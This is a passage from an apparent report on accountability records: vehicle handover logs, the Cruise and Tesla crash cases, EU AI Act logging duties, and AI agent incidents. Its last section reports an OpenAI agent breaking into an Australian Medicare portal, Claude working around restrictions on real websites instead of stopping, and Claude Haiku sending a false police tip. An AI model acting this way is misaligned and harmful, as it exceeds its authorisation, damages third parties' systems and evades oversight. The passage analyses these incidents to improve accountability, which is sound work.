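|---|---|---|
| 17:42:10 | System on | None |
| 17:58:31 | Transition demand | Unplanned event |
| 17:58:38 | System off | Driver overrode it by steering |
| 17:58:40 | Collision | None |

The record shows that the system drove for just over 16 minutes, issued a takeover demand before the driver touched the wheel, and stayed in control for seven more seconds. The cars collided about two seconds after she took control. The record has no entry for a minimum risk manoeuvre, but this is not a fault, because the regulation normally forbids the system from starting one until ten seconds after the demand.

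In Great Britain this could determine who is legally responsible. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the transport research company TRL, explains that if the automated system was in control, the company that obtained the vehicle's authorisation would be liable, not the person in the driving seat. But here the woman had just taken over, so a court that looked only at the last entry before the collision would blame her for a situation the software had been handling moments earlier.

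The two-second figure is also approximate. The times are in whole seconds, so the real interval could have been anything from just over one second to just under three. At 60 km/h, a vehicle would travel between about 17 and 50 metres in that time.

The entry "unplanned event" does not identify the fallen load or show when the sensors first detected it. A better system might have noticed it earlier and braked. The record also cannot show whether the woman was looking at the road, whether her steering caused the collision or was the best option left, or whether the system would have avoided the load if she had done nothing. The event data recorder might supply her speed and steering angle, but to answer the other questions an investigator would need camera images and the software's record of what it detected and planned, as the NTSB had for Tempe.

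### The rules at the end of 2026

In June 2026, a UNECE forum approved the first global rules for fully self-driving vehicles. The rules require a data storage system, audited safety management, and monitoring of the vehicles' performance once they are on the road, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document* says the new recorder should store time-stamped events, such as switching on and off or leaving the conditions the software was designed for. When a collision or similar event triggers it, the recorder should also store continuous data on the vehicle's movements and what its sensors detected. A correction to the draft, proposed by the working group on recorders and published by UNECE, made camera images mandatory from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after. In the example, the images would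 begin at 17:58:33, two seconds after the transition demand, so they might miss the load falling.

In countries that approve vehicles before sale, the regulation cannot come into force before the end of January 2027, although UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month. In a formal notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave these countries six months to object, and the regulation will be adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. The United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, belongs to a parallel agreement. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country in that agreement must start its own process for putting the rules into national law, but can decline if it gives written reasons.

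Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals more directly with who is accountable. Before the government will authorise a self-driving vehicle, a company must accept responsibility for how the vehicle drives itself. While the automated system is driving, the person in the driving seat generally cannot be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives. The company commits an offence if it withholds safety information from the regulator or supplies false information, and in some circumstances the manager it nominated to be responsible for that information does too. Most of the scheme still depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to have the scheme fully working in the second half of 2027.

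The United States has no comparable national law, but it does require companies to report crashes. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect in June 2025. It applies to automated driving and to "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver supervises. A company must report a crash within five days of learning about it if:

- someone died or went to hospital;
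- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user;
- an airbag inflated; or
- a vehicle had to be towed away, if the crash involved a fully automated system.

Companies must report less serious crashes of automated vehicles monthly. The duty to report applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, even if the software switched itself off just before impact. A news report or a customer's complaint counts as notice, so a company cannot wait until it has confirmed the facts. A company that fails to report fully and truthfully can face penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

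The law firm Sidley, in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, describes the 2025 version of NHTSA's crash reporting order as significantly easier for companies than the previous version, which required an initial report of the most serious crashes within one day. The order runs until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to replace it with a permanent rule, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving*.

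The order requires the company to submit a report, but not a copy of the car's data. The company writes the narrative and can ask NHTSA to keep parts of it confidential. In the Cruise case, the company's description of the crash was faulty.

### The Cruise crash

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked just before it hit her at about 19 mph, and it stopped with her underneath. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over, so the car drove on at up to 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet before stopping again. The Nissan's driver fled. The woman survived with serious injuries.

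The car's records were good enough to establish all of this. Exponent, an engineering firm hired to examine the crash, reconstructed it almost moment by moment and found that one of the car's cameras had captured the woman's legs from the impact until the final stop. By the time Cruise's staff met regulators the next day, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging.

The regulators received a less complete account. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had shown it a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that nobody from Cruise had mentioned the car moving again. The department learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video.

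Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate its conduct, concluded that staff had meant to show the full video and "let the video speak for itself", but that a poor internet connection had probably prevented some officials from seeing it clearly. The staff did not describe the dragging aloud. The firm severely criticised Cruise's leaders and their "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but it found no intention to deceive, a finding in which Cruise had an obvious interest. Even if that finding is right, Cruise's staff knew the most important fact about the crash and left the officials to notice it for themselves. A poor connection also does not explain why Cruise omitted the dragging from its public statements and its early written reports under NHTSA's crash-reporting order.

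| Body | Date | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | October 2023 | Suspension of its permits for driverless cars |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | A penalty of $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | A penalty of $1.5 million and at least two years of closer supervision |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | A $500,000 criminal fine for a false report, under an agreement that deferred prosecution |

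All three financial penalties were for failing to give a proper account, not for hitting or dragging the woman. They fit Lindberg's minimum definition of accountability, which requires a right to punish an actor for failing to inform. The suspension also reflected doubts about the cars' safety.

Together the payments came to about $2.1 million, which was tiny compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on the business. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide within days, its chief executive resigned in November, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service a year later. The forum that could withdraw a permit had much more power over the company than those that could only fine it.

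The omission would have been harder if regulators had had a standard record. Under Regulation 157, for instance, an official who saw an entry for a collision followed by one for a minimum risk manoeuvre would know that the car had probably moved again, and would have reason to ask where the woman was at the time. The official would still have to ask for the video, but would not have to rely on the company to raise the subject.

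### Benavides v. Tesla

In the Tesla case, the parties disputed whether the most useful record still existed. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so he was supposed to watch the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

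According to evidence from the plaintiffs (Benavides's family and Angulo), the car assembled a file of video and other data within minutes of the crash, sent it to Tesla, and deleted its own copy. A Florida police investigator asked Tesla for data from the car and received some, but not this file. When the plaintiffs later asked for the file, Tesla said it did not have it.

The police had kept the car's Autopilot computer. The plaintiffs' experts copied its memory chip and found traces of the deleted file, including its name and a checksum, a short code like the hashes in PeerReview's logs. The traces showed that the file had reached Tesla's servers, where Tesla then found it.

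The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had concealed the file. They used the recovered data to argue that Autopilot had detected the parked vehicle and a pedestrian but had neither braked nor warned McGee in time. They also said that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for.

Tesla denied hiding anything. Its lawyer described the handling of the data as clumsy and said the company had not realised it had the file. Tesla blamed the crash on McGee alone. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and he had admitted looking for his phone. Tesla maintained that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash.

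McGee's use of the accelerator is strong evidence against him, but it does not resolve the complaint about warnings. The evidence about the missing file shows that Tesla's answers were wrong, but not whether anyone there knew they were wrong. Either way, the plaintiffs obtained the file only because the police had kept the computer and the plaintiffs could afford experts to examine a memory chip, whereas the defendants in the Horizon cases had no such device to examine.

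On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% at fault and McGee 67%. It put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. A jury can assign percentages of responsibility, which the causal models of the Tempe crash could not provide, but it does not have to explain how it chose them.

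The trial judge let the verdict stand, and Tesla appealed. On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn it, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese report based on an article by the American website Electrek. They argue that excessive damages discourage useful innovation and that Florida law limits punitive damages to that ratio. If the limit applies to Tesla's share of the compensation, the company would pay roughly $70 million less. A Florida Senate bill to limit manufacturers' liability for driver-assistance systems stalled in committee in March, though its sponsor can introduce it again.

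No rule required Tesla to keep a handover record in 2019, and Regulation 157 would not have applied to Autopilot, because a driver using Autopilot is always supposed to be in charge. NHTSA's order now requires companies to report such crashes, on a form that includes a question about whether data is available. Investigators therefore get an early written statement they can check, but the order does not give the injured person the data.

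### Who owns, reads and keeps the data

Under American federal law, the data in an event data recorder belongs to the car's owner or lessee. Nobody else may retrieve it without consent, with some exceptions such as a court order or medical emergency. But the law covers only the device in the car, not data on the manufacturer's servers. In Benavides, Tesla's possession of the file mattered much more than who owned the car.

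UN rules mostly leave ownership of the data to national law and focus on making it readable. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* says that anyone entitled to the data should be able to retrieve it through an interface that follows a public standard, whether the data is stored in the car or elsewhere. A driver should be able to see on the car's display when the system switched on and off, although data protection rules may restrict access to the exact times. That restriction would be bad for the woman on the motorway, because her defence might depend on a difference of two seconds.

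In Britain, a manufacturer that wants a lane-keeping system officially listed as self-driving must explain how to download the data and how long it will be kept, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*.

How long records should be kept depends on their purpose. German law requires the record of who was in control to be deleted after six months, or after three years if the vehicle was in an accident. The bodies that advise on law reform in Britain recommended keeping all such records for 39 months, because an injured person usually has three years to sue, and a minor bump may not look like an accident worth recording at the time. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from the European association of car-parts suppliers, warns that keeping excessive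 or unnecessary data would raise cloud storage costs. This objection has some force for video and sensor data, but very little for the handover record, which in the example is four lines long.

Privacy is a better reason for restraint. Records of when and where people drive can reveal their workplaces, doctors and friends, and cameras film passengers and passers-by who never agreed to it. In 2023 Reuters reported that Tesla employees had shared private recordings from customers' cars among themselves. Drivers may also object to paying for a device that can help convict them, as the camera inside Uber's car helped convict Vasquez.

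Removing identifying details, as Regulation 160 does, protects the driver from some of this but makes the data harder to use in her defence. UNECE's *EDR/DSSAD informal group* (2022) reports that the UN working party on automated vehicles agreed that year on the main purposes of the handover recorder, which were to monitor safety and show when the automated system was in control. The working party accepted that others might use the data to decide liability, but the equipment is the same whatever the purpose. SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), an engineering standard, points out that a driverless car may hold the only record of a crash. Courts will therefore want its data whether or not the designers had courts in mind.

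Aviation deals with a similar conflict by restricting who can hear cockpit recordings. In the United States, the NTSB may publish a transcript of relevant cockpit conversation but not the audio. Britain's 2024 Act borrows part of this model by providing for inspectors who can investigate incidents involving automated vehicles and demand evidence, with the purpose of reducing risk, not establishing blame. These inspectors would examine the data independently on the public's behalf. An injured person seeking compensation would still have to know that the company had a copy of the data, and then get a court to order the company to hand it over.

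## The European Union's legal duty to keep logs

European law requires automated cars to keep a record, and the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will also make automatic logs compulsory for AI used in areas such as recruitment, credit, policing and border control. This duty was to begin in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed it until December 2027 at the earliest. It comes from data protection, where accountability was a principle for almost forty years before European law required companies to keep records to prove they were accountable.

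### From a principle to a record

In 1980 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted guidelines containing eight principles for handling personal data. The last, accountability, made the "data controller" accountable for following the other seven. The controller is whoever decides what data to hold and how to use it, and it remained accountable even if it paid another company to process the data. But the guidelines were not binding, and they did not require the controller to keep any evidence. They made the controller what Bovens calls the actor, but left each country to supply the forum to which it would answer.

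A 1995 EU directive required every member state to have a supervisory authority, which controllers generally had to notify before they began processing data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, dropped this general notification requirement because it had produced a lot of paperwork without always protecting people better. Instead, Article 5(2) requires a controller to comply with the regulation's principles and "be able to demonstrate" that it does. If a customer complains that a shop kept her address for too long, the shop has to show why it still needed the address. In the Horizon cases, by contrast, sub-postmasters in effect had to prove that the Post Office's records were wrong.

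Article 30 requires a record of processing that covers at least the purposes, the kinds of people and data involved, who receives the data, transfers outside the EU and, where possible, deletion dates and security measures. An entry might read: "Payroll: employees' names, bank details and salaries; shared with the tax authority; deleted after seven years." The data protection authority can ask to see the record. Each entry describes a type of activity, so the authority would not learn from it whether someone opened a particular employee's file on a given day.

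A controller that fails to keep this record risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But a missing record does not in itself make the processing unlawful or give the person concerned a right to have the data erased. The EU's Court of Justice held this in 2023, in the case of an asylum applicant in Germany who argued that the authorities had processed his file unlawfully because they lacked a proper Article 30 record. Under Lindberg's minimum definition of accountability, failing to account is likewise an offence separate from whatever the actor did.

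### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's main record-keeping duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring and policing. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices, where it often has a safety function. It also covers cars, but the Act leaves their detailed requirements to vehicle law. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system and markets it under its own name, from the *deployer*, which uses it. For recruitment software, the provider is the company that sells it and the deployer is an employer that screens applicants with it.

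Before putting a system on the market, the provider must write technical documentation describing the system's purpose, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, the origin of the training data and the system's known limits. The documentation must include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible, and the provider must keep it for ten years. The signatures partly address the problem of many hands, because they give a forum at least one named person to question.

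Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* page gives three purposes for the logs: identifying when the system may become dangerous or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use.

The Act lists the events to record only for remote biometric identification. In a guide for companies, Spain's AI supervisory agency suggests that a log might include the source of the input, the output, the time, the model version and any warnings (AESIA, 2025). The log for a system that delivers insulin would record each dose, the patient's glucose level before and after, and any change in the prescription. The Act's open wording lets one article cover both insulin pumps and recruitment software. But it also leaves the provider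 to decide which events are "relevant", whereas the UN regulation on automated lane-keeping lists the events a car must record.

Article 12 does not require the log to be tamper-evident either. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's requirements into practical checks. One of these, taken from an auditors' manual, is that the system records its actions in tamper-evident logs. The Act's cybersecurity requirement is mainly about outsiders who attack a system. A log that the provider's engineers could quietly edit, as some of Fujitsu's staff could edit Horizon's data, might therefore satisfy the wording of Article 12.

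Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months is short compared with the 39 months that Britain's law reform bodies recommended for records from automated cars, and Robodebt recipients had to account for income from several years earlier. A careful company could keep its logs for longer, but data protection law discourages keeping personal data without a good reason, so many companies will probably keep them only for the minimum period.

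Article 21 requires a provider to give an authority, "upon a reasoned request", the documents that demonstrate compliance and access to the logs the provider controls (Springlex, *Article 21 Cooperation with competent authorities*). Authorities do not receive logs routinely, so they need some other reason to suspect a problem.

The 2026 amendments to the Act gave stronger powers to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Office supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It can order a company to retain data and explain its system, and it can also enter the company's premises and question its staff. It can fine a company for misleading answers and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on one that refuses to cooperate. These powers cover all three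 of Bovens's stages, including questioning. The power to order retention would also have been useful to the police investigator in the Benavides case, who did not know that Tesla held a copy of the crash data.

Article 73 requires a provider to report a serious incident once it has established that its system caused the incident or was reasonably likely to have caused it. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider normally has up to 15 days from learning of the incident, but only 10 if someone has died and two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

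The company under suspicion therefore carries out the first investigation, much as the Post Office did, but here an authority knows about the incident and can ask for the evidence. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a review of the Act's progress in the summer of 2026, the Commission consulted on guidance for these reports in September 2025 but had not yet published a final version.

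**Explanations.** Article 86 lets a person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of a system's role in a decision about her and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most Annex III systems. The decision must have legal effects or affect her to a similar degree, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The GDPR already gives people a right to information about the logic of certain decisions made entirely by computer. Article 86 also applies when an official or manager makes the decision with a system's help.

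### A false match at a football ground

Remote biometric identification is the only use for which Article 12 lists the minimum contents of a log. It means identifying people, usually at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database.

Suppose a football club has legal permission to scan faces at its gates for supporters it has banned. It uses a system that first went on sale in January 2028. On 11 March the system wrongly matches a woman to one of the banned supporters. Two stewards confirm the match and turn her away.

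| What Article 12(3) requires | The club's entry |
|---|---|
| The start and end of each use | 11 March 2028, 13:00:04 to 15:32:40 |
| The reference database | Banned supporters |
| The input that led to a match | Image of a woman's face |
| The people who verified the result | M. Olsen and P. Berg |

The entry proves that the system was running and that it matched her image to something on the list. It does not include the name of the banned supporter she supposedly resembled, how close the match was, which version of the software made it, or when she arrived during those two and a half hours. If the club adds and removes names every week, the label "Banned supporters" does not identify which version of the list the system searched.

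The entry is also weak evidence that the stewards did their job. Article 14(5) bars the club from acting on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The log contains Olsen's and Berg's names, but it would look the same if Berg had clicked "confirm" because Olsen already had. In policing, migration, border control and asylum, the law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate, so a police log might contain only one name or none.

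AESIA recommends logging several of the missing details, including the person identified, the system's confidence in the match, the camera and location, and any software updates. Its example is less convincing, because it applies the Article 12(3) list to a face scanner that records when employees arrive at work. An employee who presents her face to a scanner is actively involved, so this may not be remote identification. If it were, two colleagues would have to verify each arrival before the employer could act on it, which would defeat the purpose of using a scanner.

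The log also leaves out everyone the system did not match. Suppose the system scans 20,000 supporters and produces 20 false matches, 12 of them of Black supporters. If 12,000 of the people scanned were Black, the false match rate would be one in 1,000 for both Black supporters and everyone else. If only 2,000 were Black, their rate would be six in 1,000, more than 13 times everyone else's. An auditor with only the matched images could not tell whether the rates were equal or that far apart.

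*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) mentions a similar real case. To protect privacy, police in Wales deleted the images of people their face recognition system did not match, which made it harder to assess whether the system was fair. Storing thousands of innocent people's faces to get better statistics would be a serious intrusion on their privacy. The club could instead test the system on volunteers. The 2026 amendments also allow deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

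### Who can see the records

| Record | Who keeps it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR record of processing | The controller | The data protection authority, on request |
| Technical documentation | The provider, for ten years | Authorities, on a reasoned request, and an outside assessor if the system needs one |
| Logs | The provider and deployer, normally for at least six months | Authorities, on a reasoned request |
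| Serious incident report | The provider and the authority that receives it | The authority, which tells equality and other rights bodies about breaches of fundamental rights |
| Article 86 explanation | The deployer writes it on request | The person affected |

The person affected has no general right to the logs. The woman at the football ground can ask the club for an explanation under Article 86, but the club might reply that missing a match is not serious enough for the article to apply. She can also use the GDPR to request a copy of her personal data, which should include the image and the fact that the system matched it.

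She would probably not get the stewards' names. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled on a request from a customer of a Finnish bank who wanted to know which employees had looked at his data. The court held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of the searches, but not to the employees' identities unless he needed them to exercise his rights. The ruling protects ordinary staff, but without the names the woman could not ask Olsen and Berg whether they had really checked.

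She can complain to the national authority that supervises AI products. The authority can obtain the log but must treat it as confidential, so she may have only the club's account of the incident and no way to compare it with the full record. The Horizon defendants were in much the same position, except that the authority can compare the two for her if it chooses to.

The amendments also changed how equality bodies and others that protect fundamental rights obtain records under the AI Act. These bodies must now ask the authority that supervises AI products, which gets the records from the company if necessary. They can still ask the company directly where other laws allow it. The change saves companies from answering several bodies at once, but it could delay an inquiry if the authority is slow or short of staff. Such a delay is more serious when the deployer may delete the records after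 six months.

### Traceability

The stated purpose of Article 12 is to ensure a suitable level of "traceability" in how a system functions. Joshua Kroll, who was lead author on *Accountable Algorithms*, gave this word a wider meaning in *Outlining Traceability* (2021). He calls a system traceable if someone can establish what it did and how and for what purpose people built it, and can use this to explain its behavior. Reviewability requires a record of the whole decision process, and traceability also requires that the records connect.

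Suppose the football club's log records more than the law requires and shows that version 4.2 of the software gave the woman's match a score of 0.71, just above the cut-off of 0.70. The investigator uses the version number to find the test report for 4.2 in the provider's technical documentation. The report shows that the provider had lowered the cut-off from 0.80 because version 4.1 missed too many banned supporters. The test photographs included few women. A signed note identifies the manager who accepted the extra false matches.

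The investigator now has a decision, a reason and a person to question. Without the version number, she would have the gate's log and a file about how engineers built the software, but could not be sure that the file described the software at the gate. The retention periods create a similar problem, because if the club deletes its log after six months, the provider's file will remain for another nine years or so with nothing to connect it to the woman.

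The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, describes tools that can make these connections. A log of the system's outputs can show which inputs caused unwanted behaviour. Each dataset has its own identifier, and a "run id" lets engineers reconstruct how they produced a particular model. These tools record technical history well, but they will not record why the manager chose to accept more false matches rather than miss more supporters unless somebody writes it down. Kroll also found gaps between what traceability requires and what the available tools provide.

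### The timetable and the missing standards

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, sets the dates now in force. The Official Journal of the European Union published it on 24 July.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, including Article 73 on serious incidents and Article 86 on explanations |
| 2 December 2027 | Classification, documentation and logging rules for Annex III systems |
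| 2 August 2028 | The same rules for Annex I systems |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. This exemption does not cover systems intended for public authorities. It applies to a whole model, so a provider that lawfully sells one unit of an Annex III system in November 2027 can go on selling identical ones without meeting the new requirements. If the football club's system had gone on sale two months earlier, the club might never have had to keep a log under the Act. The exemption also gives providers a reason to avoid major improvements.

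The EU gave two main reasons for the delay: the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. A company that follows an officially recognised European standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. Without one, it has to work out for itself which events an authority will consider relevant. The two most important standards for logs are prEN 18229-1, a draft European standard covering logging, transparency and human oversight, and ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging that European bodies plan to adopt. In December 2025, AESIA listed both as still in development, and seven months later the Omnibus still described the standards as delayed.

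The shortage of authorities is the stronger argument for the delay. Member states should have appointed them by August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum found a year later that only a few had told the Commission which office would be their contact point. Only the notifications from Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania were final. Logs do little for accountability in a country where nobody can ask for them. Starting on time might also have forced companies to build logging systems twice, first on their own interpretation of the Act and again when the standards arrived.

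But standards are an optional way to comply, and some of the duties are clear without them. A provider does not need a standard to record when a face recognition system was running, or to keep a file for six months. AESIA wrote practical guidance while the standards were unfinished. The EU could have started with these basic duties and postponed the more complicated assessments. The delay will give makers sixteen more months to prepare, and it will also leave some systems permanently outside the rules because existing models are exempt.

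*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) identifies another problem. The right to an explanation has applied since August 2026, but the logs and documents that could support an explanation are not compulsory until December 2027. Until then, a deployer can give an explanation that nobody can check.

The right to an explanation may also be hard to enforce at first. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules for classifying them along with the rest. A deployer could argue that it owes no explanation until those rules apply, or that the exemption for older systems covers it. A court might reject these arguments, since Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, but someone refused a loan in 2026 would have to bring a case to settle the question.

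The final text fixes the new dates, so the duties begin even if the standards are late again. The Commission originally proposed making the start depend partly on whether the standards and other guidance were ready.

### How record-keeping changes the people recorded

Once the duties begin, workers will know that a log may later be used to judge them. Chappidi and colleagues call the resulting changes in how people work "accountability capture". They adapt the term from Philip Agre, who argued in the 1990s that tracking work by computer also changes it. An organisation first divides the work into steps that a computer can track, then gets its staff to work in those steps. Similarly, a company that must account for an algorithm may reorganise its work around the record.

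Requiring each steward at the football ground to press "confirm" or "reject" could make the log complete but the check less careful. The stewards may spend less time comparing faces and more time making sure there are two clicks beside every match. They may also hesitate to reject a match if a mistake would appear under their names.

Chappidi and colleagues looked for such effects by recruiting 400 people with software development experience through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They asked those who said they had worked with or managed algorithmic systems to complete a longer survey, and stopped when they had 100 responses. The respondents came from 21 countries, and most had no more than five years' experience.

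| Finding | Respondents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Their organisation automatically records information about its system | 87 |
| Record-keeping changed their organisation | 58 |
| The organisation uses records to monitor or improve staff performance | 47 |
| The organisation keeps records to comply with laws or regulations | 31 |
| Employees tried to evade record-keeping or pushed back against it | 23 |
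| The organisation has to record information it would prefer not to | 16 |

Of the 58 respondents who reported a change in their organisation, 50 considered it positive. Some said colleagues had become more careful about documenting their work. Others described an "Orwellian feeling" and staff who became less active or even depressed. One said people made mass changes to information to meet their performance targets, then reversed them after the audit.

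The 87% figure matters to the argument over the AI Act's delay because, if most organisations already log their systems automatically, a basic duty to do so should not be very expensive. But many of these logs hold customer details, usage statistics or financial information, and may be of little use to someone investigating a decision. The GDPR requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need, yet one respondent believed that it and other rules "require endless retention" of business records, which shows that even people who work with these records can badly misunderstand the law.

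The survey is better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are. Nobody checked whether respondents had the experience they claimed, or whether their organisations kept the records they described. People who take paid surveys online may also differ from other professionals. The 23% figure would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points even if the 100 respondents had been chosen at random, and the uncertainty is greater because they were not. The figure also combines two very different behaviours, openly objecting to record-keeping and secretly avoiding it, for example by falsifying a log.

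The survey also does not isolate the effect of legal duties, since fewer than a third of respondents said their organisations kept records to comply with the law. Many respondents were describing ordinary performance monitoring. Employees may resist a log that their manager uses to rank them but accept one that only an accident investigator can open. Chappidi and colleagues suggest that organisations restrict the use of accountability records for monitoring staff. The AI Act's logging articles do not include this restriction, although the GDPR limits the reuse of personal data for new purposes.

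Better technology could expose some of the evasion. If a hash-chained log had recorded every edit, the auditor would have seen that people changed their figures before the audit and later changed them back.

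## AI agents: records of what they did and who must answer for it

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions with software tools, such as a web browser. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal agent belonging to the American AI company OpenAI was researching medical spending when it broke into an Australian government statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent had earlier failed to get unpublished data from another public body. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

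Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after reviewing "billions" of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public |
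| 11 September | Staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the portal has the weakness OpenAI described |

According to the email, the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. It had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model reached patients' records, and offered to supply supporting evidence.

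By then the company had known about the breach for at least 29 days. By comparison, American car makers have five days to report a serious crash involving automated driving. The government then added its own delay, because the prime minister's office did not learn of the incident until nine days after the email.

OpenAI apologised in September for the breach and for its slow response. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a review, and its *Terms of Reference* included whether existing laws, penalties and reporting duties were adequate. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but did not publish the review itself. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government plans a regulator with power to impose significant penalties, including on companies that fail to report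 incidents rapidly. One recommendation suggests a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm done by their models.

OpenAI will not face criminal penalties, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, says it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law.

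### Who held the records

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes similar behaviour by the company's own model, Claude. During tests and internal work, Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

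In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

In both cases the company held the agent's log. Services Australia could examine its own server and the Philadelphia police could reread the tip, but the company's files contained the task each agent was working on and the steps that led it to the website. Police and courts can often compel a company to produce such files, but only if they know that something has happened. Services Australia and the Philadelphia police each learned of the incident from the company that had caused it.

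Parliament made more progress than the police did. An OpenAI executive apologised to a parliamentary inquiry into AI, and the minister tabled the correspondence at a senator's request. But these documents are not the agent's log, and they mainly show how officials and OpenAI handled the incident.

A legal duty to report would help, but only if the company notices the incident. OpenAI took almost two months to find the breach in its own records. If the reporting deadline starts when a company learns of an incident, as it does under the EU's AI Act, a company that rarely checks its logs will have few incidents to report. The Australian review also recommended exploring legal protection for developers who disclose incidents and near misses, which would make it less risky to look for them.

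### What an agent's audit trail must contain

A log that records only an agent's final answer is of little use, because the damage may have happened many steps earlier. For the Medicare breach, a forum would need at least these records:

| Record | What it should state |
|---|---|
| Identity | Which agent and model version acted, and which company ran it |
| Authority | Who set the research task, and which websites and methods it covered |
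| Tool calls | The exact requests that the agent sent to the portal |
| Results | What the server returned, copied from the server's reply and not from the agent's summary |
| Approvals | Who allowed a model without the usual safeguards to use the live internet |

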